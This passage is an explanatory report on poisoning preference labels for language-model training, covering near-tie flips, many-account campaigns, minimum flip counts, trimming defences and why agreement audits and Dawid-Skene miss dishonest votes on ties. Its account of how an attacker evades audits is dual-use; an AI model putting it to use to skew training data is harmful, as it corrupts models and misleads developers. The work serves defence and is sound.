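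A trait may also be invisible in individual pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used an existing method to select 25,000 pairs from a public collection of 740,000. The selected pairs looked unrelated to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but training on them with DPO made models more sycophantic. Training on another selection made models more malicious. Although an annotator can't choose pairs this way, the result shows that an auditor could read every pair and fail to see what the labels have in common.

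Hu and colleagues also found a way to describe such hidden traits. Their method searches for an instruction that, when given to a model, makes the chosen responses more probable in much the same way as training would. The model then puts the instruction into words, and a second model uses them to predict how training would change behaviour. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three attempts produced an instruction that clearly revealed the trait. On randomly selected pairs, the scores were close to zero. The researchers caution that one instruction may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. A few dozen flips among thousands of honest labels might well not be prominent enough, so the method seems better suited to finding a large campaign than a single attacker.

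### Knowing how honest annotators would vote

The auditor also needs to know p, and getting it wrong can incriminate honest people. Suppose the auditor treats a group of pairs as exact ties, but 60 percent of honest annotators prefer the joke. An average honest annotator then looks like the attacker who leans to 60 percent, and the ratio against them reaches 1,000 after about 340 labels. A longer record makes this worse, because the false evidence accumulates.

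With labels from only three other annotators, the estimate of p for a tie is typically off by nearly 30 percentage points. It would take almost 100 labels on the same pair to be fairly sure of getting within 10 points. *ResponseRank* trained on only one of MultiPref's four labels per pair, to imitate typical data collection. When a pair has only one label, there are no others to compare it with.

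Random errors on single pairs partly cancel out over a record, so errors that follow the trait are more dangerous. An auditor could estimate how much honest annotators like jokes by averaging over many pairs and people, but can't safely use an estimate from another project. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in Anthropic's data. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a tool that measures how strongly annotators favour each trait on a fixed list, gave politeness a score of 0.14 in MultiPref and only 0.01 in general Chatbot Arena data.

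A trained preference model can estimate p for every pair, but its estimates may be too close to 0 or 1. *How Humans Help LLMs* corrected for this before using such models. It sorted half of each dataset into 30 equal groups by predicted probability and adjusted the predictions in each group to match the labels. The correction matters for an audit because if a model predicts that 5 percent of honest annotators will choose a response and the real figure is 20 percent, three votes for it can appear to give a ratio of 8,000 when the true ratio is at most 125. Even after correction, predictions can be right on average but wrong for some kinds of pairs, such as those with jokes. If the training labels include the attacker's, the predictions will also be partly skewed toward the attacker's choices.

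Even if p is exactly right for the average honest annotator, individuals differ. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, although most people in the dataset strongly prefer lists. In a test for a suspected campaign favoring paragraphs, an honest annotator in that minority would build up a high ratio. A high ratio can therefore show that an annotator's labels lean consistently one way, but that lean may be an honest preference.

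### Votes spread over many accounts

An attacker can keep each account's record short by using more accounts. Suppose 6,400 accounts each label five exact ties between a response with a joke and one without, and 200 of the accounts belong to an attacker who always votes for the joke. Five votes for the joke are only 32 times as likely from one of the attacker's accounts as from an honest one, and 1 in 32 honest annotators will vote that way by chance.

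The auditor can still look at all the accounts together. If everyone were honest, about 200 accounts, give or take 30, would have voted for the joke all five times. With the attacker's accounts, the total would be about 394. The excess is unmistakable, but the auditor can't tell which half of the 394 belong to the attacker. The survey about stealing works the same way. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) explains that the coins let respondents deny their answers while researchers can still estimate the rate of stealing in the whole population.

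Statisticians call one approach to this kind of problem "higher criticism". It compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) takes the term from John Tukey's story of a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and found 11 significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce about 12, so the 11 findings weren't evidence of real effects. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes the general model, in which a small share of cases follow one distribution and the rest follow another. Here, the small share would be the attacker's accounts. But an excess of five-out-of-five records isn't proof of an attack, because honest annotators with firm tastes also produce more of them than coin flips would.

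With one relevant label per account, even the excess of perfect records disappears. The 200 attackers would raise the share of votes for the joke from 50 percent to about 51.6 percent, and the data would look as if honest annotators liked jokes slightly more. No test on the votes can separate the two explanations unless the auditor already knows p to within about a percentage point. *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (2013) proves a related result for yes-or-no data. When each observation bears on too few of the possible effects, every test is powerless, however strong the effects are. Continuous measurements behave differently, presumably because a strong effect can produce an extreme value, which is impossible in a yes-or-no vote.

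Spreading votes across many accounts costs money, though. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* calculates this cost by dividing the number of votes an attacker needs by the number each account can safely cast, then multiplying by the price of an account. If an audit catches accounts after ten votes, 1,000 votes require 100 accounts. Identity checks raise the price of each account. According to the paper, an attacker who can hire many real people would still be almost impossible to stop.

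When one person controls the accounts, the auditor may be able to link them. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) reviews methods that find workers with several identities by grouping accounts that behave similarly. With good independent evidence that accounts belong together, such as a shared payment address, the auditor can multiply their ratios as if the accounts were one record. Two accounts with five votes each for the joke then give a ratio of 1,024, the same as one account with ten. Grouping accounts because they all vote for jokes would not justify this, since the auditor would be counting the same votes twice.

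A developer can also give more work to fewer annotators, as Anthropic did with its 143 annotators. A longer record for each annotator makes a consistent bias easier to find, but each annotator then has more influence on the model, whether they are an attacker or just have unusual tastes.

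## How much a flipped close comparison changes the model

The fourth premise of the deniability argument is that unremarkable labels still change the model that learns from them. This can be true even of near-ties, because the effect of a flipped label depends on how much the two responses differ in their features. Two birthday messages can be about equally popular and still differ a great deal, so picking the wrong one can have a large effect even if the error looks tiny.

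### The effect of one label

In a reward model with fixed features, training adjusts only the weights, w. The feature difference, v, is A's features minus B's. The predicted reward difference, d, is w·v, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of v. The Bradley-Terry formula converts d into a, the probability that the model currently assigns to A.

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the penalty, which is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest. If the annotator picks A, the penalty is −log a and its gradient is −(1 − a)v. If the annotator picks B, the penalty is −log(1 − a) and its gradient is av. Flipping the label from A to B therefore changes the gradient by

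av + (1 − a)v = v.

Flipping a vote changes the weight update by v whatever the model currently predicts, because the predicted probability cancels when one update is subtracted from the other. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.98. An honest vote for A moves the weights by only 0.02v, because the model already predicts that vote, while a flipped vote moves them by 0.98v in the opposite direction. At a probability of 0.5, each vote moves the weights by 0.5v in its own direction. The two updates differ by v in both cases.

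*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the same result for DPO, where the shift is βv. The proof assumes a log-linear policy, which is a language model in which the probability of each response is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of fixed features.

How much flipped labels change the finished model depends on the other labels. Suppose 100 pairs differ only in whether the response has a joke, and honest votes split 50 to 50. The model learns a weight of zero for jokes. Ten flips in favor of jokes make the split 60 to 40, and the weight rises to ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With 10,000 such pairs, the same ten flips would raise it to only about 0.004.

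### What changes in a neural network

When developers train a whole neural network, the features change along with the weights. Yang and colleagues show that the shift from a flip is then β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. This formula also has no factor for how close the preference is. But the shift varies as the network trains, so a single calculation doesn't hold throughout training. With a separate reward model, the shift applies to the rewards, and the effect on the chatbot depends on a second stage of training.

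A developer can still estimate how a single label affected a reward model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) does this by approximating each training label's effect on the model's errors on a small validation set. In its simulations, an expert labels the validation set, and the method identifies which of a non-expert's labels helped or hurt most.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, compared flips on close and clear pairs. The experiment swapped 30 percent of the labels in Anthropic's older preference data, which has 160,800 training pairs, and then trained two neural reward models. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed what the models learned. The smaller model, with 86 million parameters, reversed its original preference on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 23 percent when the swaps were on the pairs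 with the largest margins.

This is good evidence that flips on close pairs can matter in neural networks, but the size of the gap is puzzling. With fixed features, reversing the clearest pairs should do the most damage to what the model learns about the traits honest annotators care about, since those pairs tend to differ most in them. Wu doesn't explain how the margins were calculated, so the result is hard to interpret. One annotator also couldn't come close to swapping 30 percent of a dataset.

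### Near-ties that matter and near-ties that don't

Suppose a reward model for birthday messages has two features, warmth and humour, with weights of 2 and 0. Honest annotators value warmth and, on average, don't care about humour. The table shows three pairs. The size of the shift is the length of the feature difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

| How A differs from B | Feature difference | Honest chance of picking A | Size of shift |
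|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 1 |
| Funnier | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 1 |
| Almost identical | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.52 | 0.07 |

Two of these pairs are near-ties, but flipping the label on the pair with the joke shifts the gradient 14 times as much as flipping it on the pair whose responses are almost identical. Preferences are close on the joke pair because annotators don't care about the difference between its responses.

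A near-tie can also come from a trade-off. If annotators gave humour a weight of 1, a message that was half a unit less warm and one unit funnier would have the same reward as its rival. Flipping that comparison would produce a shift of size 1.12, larger than for the pair where one message is plainly warmer.

The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. An attacker who wants more jokes can flip the pair that differs only in humour, which raises the weight on jokes and leaves warmth alone. Flipping the pair that differs only in warmth would lower the weight on warmth, which doesn't help this attacker. An auditor who tested the model on pairs with a clear winner might find nothing wrong, because humour doesn't decide those pairs. Even untargeted damage can be hard to see in such a test. When Wu randomly swapped 10 percent of labels, the smaller model reversed its preference on 11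 percent of test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

The model receives only features, which can be identical even when a person would see two different responses. In their paper on defences, Yang and colleagues used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, and turned each prompt and response into 384 features. In 35,256 of the pairs, the two responses had identical features, so flipping the label had no effect. This was probably because the software cut each text off after 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and a long prompt left no room for the response. Readers may still have strongly preferred one response in some of those pairs.

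### How often a dishonest vote changes the label

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker's vote differs from the honest one, but on a tie the two often match. An attacker who always votes for the joke would honestly have preferred it half the time, so ten votes on exact ties change only about five labels. On pairs where 5 percent of honest annotators pick the joke, ten votes change nine or ten labels. If the feature differences are equally large, a dishonest vote on a tie has about half the effect of one on a clear pair.

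The same limit appears in the model of Kusaka and colleagues, who treat an attack as a change in the probability of each label. Because no probability can exceed 1, an attacker can raise a label's probability by at most 0.5 if the pair is tied at 0.5, but by up to 0.95 if it starts at 0.05. Yang and colleagues study an attacker who sees the honest labels first and chooses which to reverse. That attacker does not face this limit, because every reversal changes a label.

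If three annotators judge each pair and the majority decides, a dishonest vote matters only when the other two annotators disagree. On a tie they disagree half the time, and the attacker's honest vote would have differed half the time, so one dishonest vote in four changes the result. On the pair with 5 percent support for the joke, the other two disagree less than 10 percent of the time, and only about one dishonest vote in 11 changes the result. Majority voting thus protects clear pairs much better than ties, so a dishonest vote is most likely to change the result on a tie.

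The fourth premise therefore holds for some near-ties. A flip has its full effect when the responses differ in the trait the attacker wants to promote, and almost no effect when the responses are nearly identical. But many of the attacker's votes on ties aren't flips. In the previous section, ten votes for jokes on exact ties were enough for a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and only about five of those votes would have changed a label.

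### How many flips an attacker needs

Because each flip has a limited effect, a developer can work out a minimum number of flips for a given change in the model. Yang and colleagues start from the model that the attacker wants and calculate the gradient of all the honest labels at that point. Its length, which we can call the pull, measures how strongly honest data would move the model away again. The flips have to cancel the pull. If no response's feature vector is longer than 1, no feature difference is longer than 2, and no flip contributes more than 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

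pull / 2β

flips. With β equal to 1 and a pull of 10, the minimum is five. Real pairs usually offer less. If every feature difference has length 1, the attacker needs at least ten flips, and if the only pairs available are as similar as the almost identical messages in the table, more than 140.

These minimums assume that all the shifts point the same way. Shifts at right angles to each other add up more slowly, so 100 of them, each of length 1, have a combined length of only 10. Yang and colleagues use this to give a stricter test. A developer who knows the length of the longest feature difference in a dataset, and how closely any two differences line up, can sometimes prove that no set of K flips would produce the attacker's model. If the test fails, such a set may or may not exist. Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general.

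The minimum number of flips can still be small in practice. In one experiment on 50 Reddit pairs, a DPO-trained model with seven flipped labels ended up about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the attacker's target. The researchers had built the target from seven flips, so they knew it was reachable.

Kusaka and colleagues take a different approach to the minimum. Labels affect a reward model with fixed features only through a sum of feature differences, weighted by how often each response wins, so two sets of label changes that produce the same sum produce the same model. If two pairs have identical feature differences, for example, a change towards A on one and an equal change towards B on the other cancel out and leave the model unchanged.

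Only the part of a planned change that survives this cancelling affects the model, and it can be written as one number per pair. Kusaka and colleagues prove that the total change in labels must be at least the sum of the squares of these numbers divided by the largest of them. If the surviving part is 0.1 on each of 1,000 pairs, the minimum is 10/0.1, or 100 labels. Their upper bound shows that the smallest attack with the same effect often changes far fewer labels than the original plan, especially when a dataset has many more pairs than the model has features. Richer features generally increase the number of labels an attacker must change, because fewer changes cancel.

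They also tested the theory on language models trained in full with DPO, starting from an attack that flipped 5 percent of labels to make responses longer. On Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs, removing redundant changes cut the number of flips by 20 to 30 percent for models with 3,072 to 5,120 features. On a dataset of 73,907 pairs, the reduction was 8 to 13 percent. A dataset of 3,820 pairs showed no reduction, because the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs for testing, which left slightly fewer training pairs than even the smallest model had features. Using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. On the largest dataset, the smallest model's responses grew by 27 percent instead of 55 percent.

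A developer can't safely estimate risk from how many flips a known attack used, since a version that needs fewer may exist. The lower bounds are more useful, but both papers' bounds assume fixed features. Kusaka and colleagues also consider changing features, but only under a worst-case assumption that they call too conservative to be realistic.

### Limiting the damage without finding the attacker

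The size of a flip's effect depends on the pair, not the vote, so a developer can calculate it before training without knowing which labels are false. Yang and colleagues base two defences on this. They give each pair an impact score equal to β times the length of its feature difference. Reversing a label only reverses the sign of the difference, so an attacker who controls only labels can't change the score.

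Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest, where K is the developer's upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives the top K less weight, with the lowest weight for the highest score. In the main experiment, K was 48,000. Within the top K, the highest-scoring pair had a weight of about 0.09, the middle one about 0.3, and the last few almost 1.

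For Trim-K, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average gradient can stray from what the full set of honest labels would give. With N pairs in total, and δ as the highest score left after trimming, the limit is

bias from discarded honest labels + Kδ / (N − K).

The bound holds for any choice of up to K flips. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 1, the rest have a score of 0.07, and K is 50. Without a defence, 50 flips could shift the average gradient by 0.05, compared with less than 0.004 after trimming.

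The drawback of trimming is the bias it introduces. Yang and colleagues give a general formula for the maximum bias, which is 0.0535 in this example, more than the attack could have done to an undefended model. The maximum always exceeds the attack's largest possible effect, because the formula includes the combined scores of the top K pairs, which are exactly the pairs the worst attack would use. The actual bias can be much smaller if the model learns roughly the same things from the remaining pairs as it would from the discarded ones. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trimming helps, and Yang and colleagues say that the bound doesn't rank one defence above another.

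In the main experiment, the researchers flipped 30 percent of the 160,000 Reddit pairs and used KL divergence to measure how far each trained model was from one trained on honest labels. KL divergence is 0 when two models give the same probabilities to every response. When the flipped pairs were the 48,000 with the highest scores, trimming reduced the distance from 0.155 without a defence to 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K.

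Both methods made things worse against flips chosen to move the model towards a particular target, raising the distance from 0.289 to 0.335 with Trim-K and to 0.320 with Soft-Trim-K. Only 42 percent of the flipped pairs were among the top 48,000, so Trim-K discarded 27,768 honest pairs to remove 20,232 flipped ones. That left fewer honest labels to counteract the remaining flips.

An extra penalty for moving away from the starting model did help. Without trimming, it reduced the distance to 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it further to 0.118. But the penalty also limits how much the model learns from honest labels, so even with no flips it left the model at a distance of 0.069.

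A smaller experiment repeated the targeted attack with 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets: the Reddit data, Anthropic's older data (HH-RLHF), and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge. The table gives the distance from the honestly trained model, so lower is better. The distances aren't comparable with those above because each test prompt here had two responses instead of 100.

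| Dataset | Labels flipped | No defence | Trim-K | Penalty only | Trim-K and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Reddit | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

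When 30 percent of labels were flipped, the penalty provided nearly all the protection and trimming added little. At 5 percent, the penalty did more harm than the attack. The 200 dishonest accounts in the previous section's example made up about 3 percent of annotators, so against an attack of that size these defences would probably do more harm than they prevented.

The harm from discarding honest data also depends on K, which a developer has to guess. The guarantee fails if K is too low, but setting it too high discards more honest labels. When Yang and colleagues trained on entirely honest Reddit data but set K to 48,000, Trim-K moved the model 0.018 away from the one trained on all the data, and Soft-Trim-K moved it 0.007. In another test, with 20 percent of labels flipped, they chose the K that brought the model closest to the honestly trained one. A real developer couldn't choose K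 this way, because it requires already having an honestly trained model. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best K was zero in eight of nine runs.

The pairs that Trim-K discards are also the most informative. In the two-feature example, it would remove the pair in which one message is plainly warmer and the pair in which one message has a joke before it removed the pair of nearly identical messages. A developer who used it to protect the model from a campaign about jokes would also lose much of the evidence about warmth.

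Results for a small neural network were similar. With 30 percent of labels flipped, Trim-K alone increased the distance from 0.213 to 0.297. The penalty alone reduced it to 0.141, and using both reduced it to 0.115. Because a neural network's scores change during training, the combined method was also tested with scores recalculated every 500 steps, which reduced the distance to 0.106.

Other defences use the labels as well as the features. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to labels that seem unreliable. Its simulations include flips concentrated on pairs that differ in a trait unrelated to honest preferences, much like the pair with the joke. In one set of these simulations, it had the lowest error of the methods compared. But it needed honest validation data to set its parameters, and no method recovered honest annotators' preferences when 40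 percent of labels were flipped.

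## What agreement scores can and cannot see

The third premise of the deniability argument is that auditors look for labels that stand out. A common method is an agreement audit, which compares an annotator's labels with those of others who judged the same pairs. An annotator who keeps disagreeing with the others may be careless, have unusual tastes, or be trying to steer the model.

### Three measures of agreement

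Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators pick the same response. It flatters them, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, gives the formula as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept their overall share of votes for each option but cast them at random. When the order of the two responses is random, each annotator picks the first about half the time. Chance agreement is then one half, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so raw agreement of 80 percent gives a kappa of 0.6.

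Kappa compares two annotators who labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of annotators and missing labels, which suits preference data because each person sees only a small part of the dataset. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a large set of evenly balanced two-way votes, alpha and kappa have the same value.

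On a rating scale, alpha can also weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones, for example by using the squared distance between ratings. On a six-step scale like Nvidia's, numbered 1 to 6, two slight preferences on opposite sides (3 and 4) then count as 1, and votes at opposite ends count as 25. An annotator who exaggerates a preference on a near-tie loses more agreement than one who reports a slight preference, but an auditor can see this only if the developer kept the ratings, not just the winners.

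James stresses that all these scores measure consistency. Biased guidelines can lead annotators to agree, and ambiguous questions can lead them to disagree. Agreement on preferences is also often low to begin with. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read responses before choosing, collected new labels for existing preference pairs. Alpha was 0.25, and the new labels matched the original ones 59 percent of the time. At that level, an honest annotator scores only nine percentage points higher than someone flipping a coin. An auditor with one other label per pair needs about 120 pairs for that gap to reach twice the standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves a score.

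### Why a vote on a tie gives no signal

If an honest annotator picks response A with probability p, two honest annotators both pick A with probability p² and both pick B with probability (1 − p)². They therefore agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This is 0.905 when p is 0.95, 0.52 when p is 0.6, and 0.5 on an exact tie. Now suppose one of them has other motives and picks A with probability q. The chance of agreeing with the honest annotator becomes

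qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

When p is one half, expected agreement is one half for every value of q. So an annotator who always votes for the joke has the same expected agreement as one who always votes against it, one who flips a coin, and one who judges honestly.

Comparing the vote with a majority of honest annotators doesn't help, because on an exact tie the majority is equally likely to favour either side. Accomplices would raise an attacker's score. If 3 percent of the other annotators belonged to the same campaign, an attacker would match a randomly chosen annotator on 51.5 percent of ties, slightly more often than an honest annotator would.

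Kappa also fails to detect the attacker, although its formula includes the numbers that would reveal the attack. Suppose the auditor records each vote on a tie as "joke" or "no joke". The attacker votes for the joke every time and an honest annotator half the time, so chance agreement is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Observed agreement is also 0.5, which makes kappa zero, the same as for two honest annotators. The attacker's share of votes for jokes enters the calculation but cancels out. The likelihood ratio retains that information, so ten votes for jokes on exact ties can be strong evidence by that test even though they provide none in an agreement audit.

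### An audit of 1,000 labels

Suppose an annotator labels 800 clear pairs, where p is 0.95, and 200 exact ties. The auditor compares each label with one from an honest annotator.

| How the annotator votes | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly on every pair | 0.824 | 0.65 |
| Dishonestly on the 200 ties | 0.824 | 0.65 |
| Dishonestly on 200 of the clear pairs | 0.653 | 0.31 |

An honest annotator can expect 724 matches on the clear pairs and 100 on the ties. Dishonest votes on the ties leave both numbers unchanged. If the annotator instead picks the unpopular response on 200 clear pairs, the expected matches on those pairs drop from 181 to 10. The standard error of the total is about 11 matches, so the auditor would almost certainly notice the difference.

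The third premise therefore holds for agreement audits. These audits measure disagreement, and a dishonest vote on an exact tie causes no more disagreement than an honest vote.

Few real pairs are exact ties, though. Suppose p is 0.6 on the 200 close pairs. Expected agreement is then 0.828 for an honest annotator and 0.804 for one who always takes the less popular side on those pairs, a difference of about two standard errors. An auditor who flagged everyone scoring 0.804 or lower would wrongly flag about 15 of every 1,000 honest annotators, and would miss about half of those who always took the less popular side.

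An attacker who promotes a particular trait may be even harder to detect, because the response with that trait won't always be the less popular one. If the joke is the popular choice on half of the close pairs and the unpopular choice on the other half, an attacker who always votes for it has an expected agreement of 0.824, which is four fewer matches out of 1,000 than an honest annotator would have.

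Some audits use much looser cut-offs. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, measured how often each paid worker matched the majority of the seven others who had labelled the same post. It treated anyone below 25 percent as malicious, and later accepted only workers who had reached 50 percent on at least 20 labels. The aim was to catch people who hadn't read the posts, and the cut-offs seem reasonable for that. But in the 1,000-label example, even the annotator who voted dishonestly on 200 clear pairs would match a majority of seven about 67 percent of the time and pass.

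Agreement scores for a whole dataset reveal even less. If 3 percent of the annotators in the example voted dishonestly on 200 clear pairs each, kappa for the dataset would fall only from 0.65 to about 0.63. If they voted dishonestly on the ties instead, agreement wouldn't fall at all.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A simple agreement audit treats every annotator as an equally good yardstick. The Dawid-Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates how reliable each person is and uses that to decide whose labels to trust. For a two-way choice, it gives each annotator two accuracies, the chance of answering A when A is right and the chance of answering B when B is right. It estimates these together with the right answers, in a loop:

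1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracies from how often they match the current answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 votes for A, and two with accuracies of 0.6 vote for B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the model outputs the more accurate annotator's choice rather than the majority's.

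The accuracies come entirely from agreement. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), a paper on the notes that users of the social network X add to posts, points out that a reliable annotator in this kind of model is one who agrees with the consensus. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a symmetry that illustrates the same point. In some related models, reversing every answer, along with the signs of the annotators' abilities and the items' difficulties, does not change how well the model fits the labels. Starting from the majority vote steers the calculation away from the reversed solution.

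*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same approach to preference labels. Its method assumes that each pair has a true preference, estimates that preference and each annotator's reliability, and uses both to weight the training data. The assumption is reasonable for the question about South Africa's president, but two equally popular birthday messages have no true winner. In the 1,000-label example, with enough other labels on each pair, an honest annotator would score 95 percent on the clear pairs and 50 percent on the ties, for an estimated accuracy of about 0.86, and an annotator who voted dishonestly on the ties would also average 0.86.

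The model's two separate accuracies can still help. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) notes that Dawid-Skene can represent annotators who behave differently depending on the right answer. This doesn't help if the answers are "first response" and "second response", since jokes appear equally often in both positions. But suppose all 1,000 pairs compare a response with a joke to one without, and the joke response is better in half of the clear pairs. The auditor relabels the answers "joke" and "no joke" and fits the model again.

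| Annotator | Accuracy when the joke wins | Accuracy when it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Always votes for the joke on ties | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The averages are the same, but the 20-point gap is far larger than chance would produce. The attacker's labels are the same as before, but the auditor now records them differently. As with likelihood ratios, the auditor has to think of the trait first, and an honest annotator who loves jokes could show the same gap.

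*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested the model against a coordinated attack in which 27 percent of workers were malicious. The attack could change nearly half of the model's results on whether smiles were genuine, with about eight labels per item, but at most about 2 percent of its results on the sentiment of tweets, with 20 labels per item. The extra labels probably made the sentiment results harder to change, although the smiles may also have been harder to judge.

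Later work found that the 2018 approach hid malicious accounts less well on gold questions, which have known answers. In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues report that accounts using it scored much lower than honest workers on these questions. Accounts using a newer approach scored higher than honest workers on two of four datasets and lower on the other two. All of these tasks had right answers to check against, which near-ties lack.

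Another defence is to limit any one worker's influence. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun et al., 2021) tested two ways of doing this on numerical ratings. One splits the workers who rated an item into groups, takes a weighted average in each group, and uses the median of those averages. The other estimates each worker's influence on the result to find and remove suspicious workers. Both substantially reduced the errors that malicious workers caused. They would probably help less with preference votes, because a vote for A or B can't be extreme in the way a false rating can.

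### Scoring close pairs separately

An auditor can detect dishonest votes more easily from the same labels by scoring close and clear pairs separately. In the example where p is 0.6 on the close pairs, the 800 clear pairs add chance variation to the score but no evidence about the dishonest votes. On the 200 close pairs alone, expected agreement is 0.52 for an honest annotator and 0.40 for one who always takes the less popular side. This difference is 3.4 standard errors, up from about two when all the pairs are scored together.

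More labels per pair help further. If the auditor compares each vote with the majority of seven honest annotators, expected agreement is 0.54 for the honest annotator and 0.29 for the dishonest one, a difference of about seven standard errors. But this works only because the dishonest annotator consistently opposes the majority. Someone who always votes for the joke, when the joke is popular on half of these pairs and unpopular on the rest, has an expected agreement of 0.50, only about one standard error below an honest annotator. On exact ties, expected agreement is still the same for honest and dishonest annotators.

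The auditor also has to know which pairs are close, and split labels are an unreliable guide even with three honest labels per pair. In a set of 800 clear pairs and 200 exact ties, about 114 clear pairs and 150 ties would have split labels. If the auditor treated every split pair as close, more than two fifths of the pairs classified as close would be clear, and about 50 ties would be classified as clear.

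When sorting pairs into clear and close, the auditor should leave out the label under audit. Otherwise, a dishonest vote on a clear pair splits the labels and makes the pair look close, and the auditor then excuses the vote because people often disagree on close pairs.

Separate scoring also makes the audit fairer to honest annotators. One whose queue had 500 clear pairs and 500 exact ties would have an expected raw agreement of only 0.70, compared with 0.82 for one with 800 clear pairs and 200 ties. A single cut-off would penalise the first annotator for being given harder pairs.

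### Estimating difficulty and skill together

Some models estimate the difficulty of each item along with the skill of each annotator, so the auditor doesn't have to sort the pairs first. One of the best known is GLAD, from 2009. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, the chance that an annotator gives the right answer is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃᵇ),

where a is the annotator's ability and b is how easy the item is. The table shows the result for two annotators.

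| Ability | Clear pair (b = 1.5) | Close pair (b = 0.2) | Exact tie (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Ability makes no difference on an exact tie, so a vote there can't be used to estimate an annotator's ability. This means honest annotators no longer lose credit for judging ties, but dishonest votes on ties also go unpenalized.

GLAD's main advantage for a developer is that it doesn't put too much confidence in the winner of a close vote. Suppose three annotators with an ability of 2 split two to one on the close pair. GLAD gives the majority answer a probability of 0.60, while Dawid-Skene, with an accuracy of 0.86 for each annotator, gives it 0.86. Flipping one majority vote moves GLAD's probability by 0.20 and Dawid-Skene's by 0.72. If the developer trains on these probabilities instead of just the winners, GLAD limits the damage from a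 dishonest vote without identifying who cast it, but it limits the influence of honest votes equally.

Other models of this kind come from item response theory, the study of exams. The simplest, the Rasch model, subtracts difficulty from ability instead of multiplying ability by ease, so the chance of a right answer falls towards zero on a very difficult item. This could suit a trick question that misleads most people, but not a choice between two equally good messages, where the chance of picking either is a half. A more elaborate version adds a minimum chance of guessing correctly.

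Wullschleger and colleagues tested how well such models work without an answer key. They used six datasets of images, music and text that had both crowd labels and expert answers, and fitted each model with and without the expert answers. On five of the six, the two versions produced similar estimates of annotators' ability. The exception was a set of images with three labels each, the fewest of any dataset and about as many as preference pairs often get. Estimates of difficulty, which an auditor of preferences needs to tell which pairs are close, were less consistent. The more elaborate models estimated it poorly even on a dataset with about 51 labels per image.

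The researchers also simulated bad annotators on a set of animal photographs by randomizing all the labels from up to half the annotators. Every method coped with a few bad annotators. Dawid-Skene generally did better when there were few, and the item response models did better when there were many. But random labels cause errors on easy and hard photographs alike, so the test doesn't show how well these models would handle someone who is dishonest only on close pairs.

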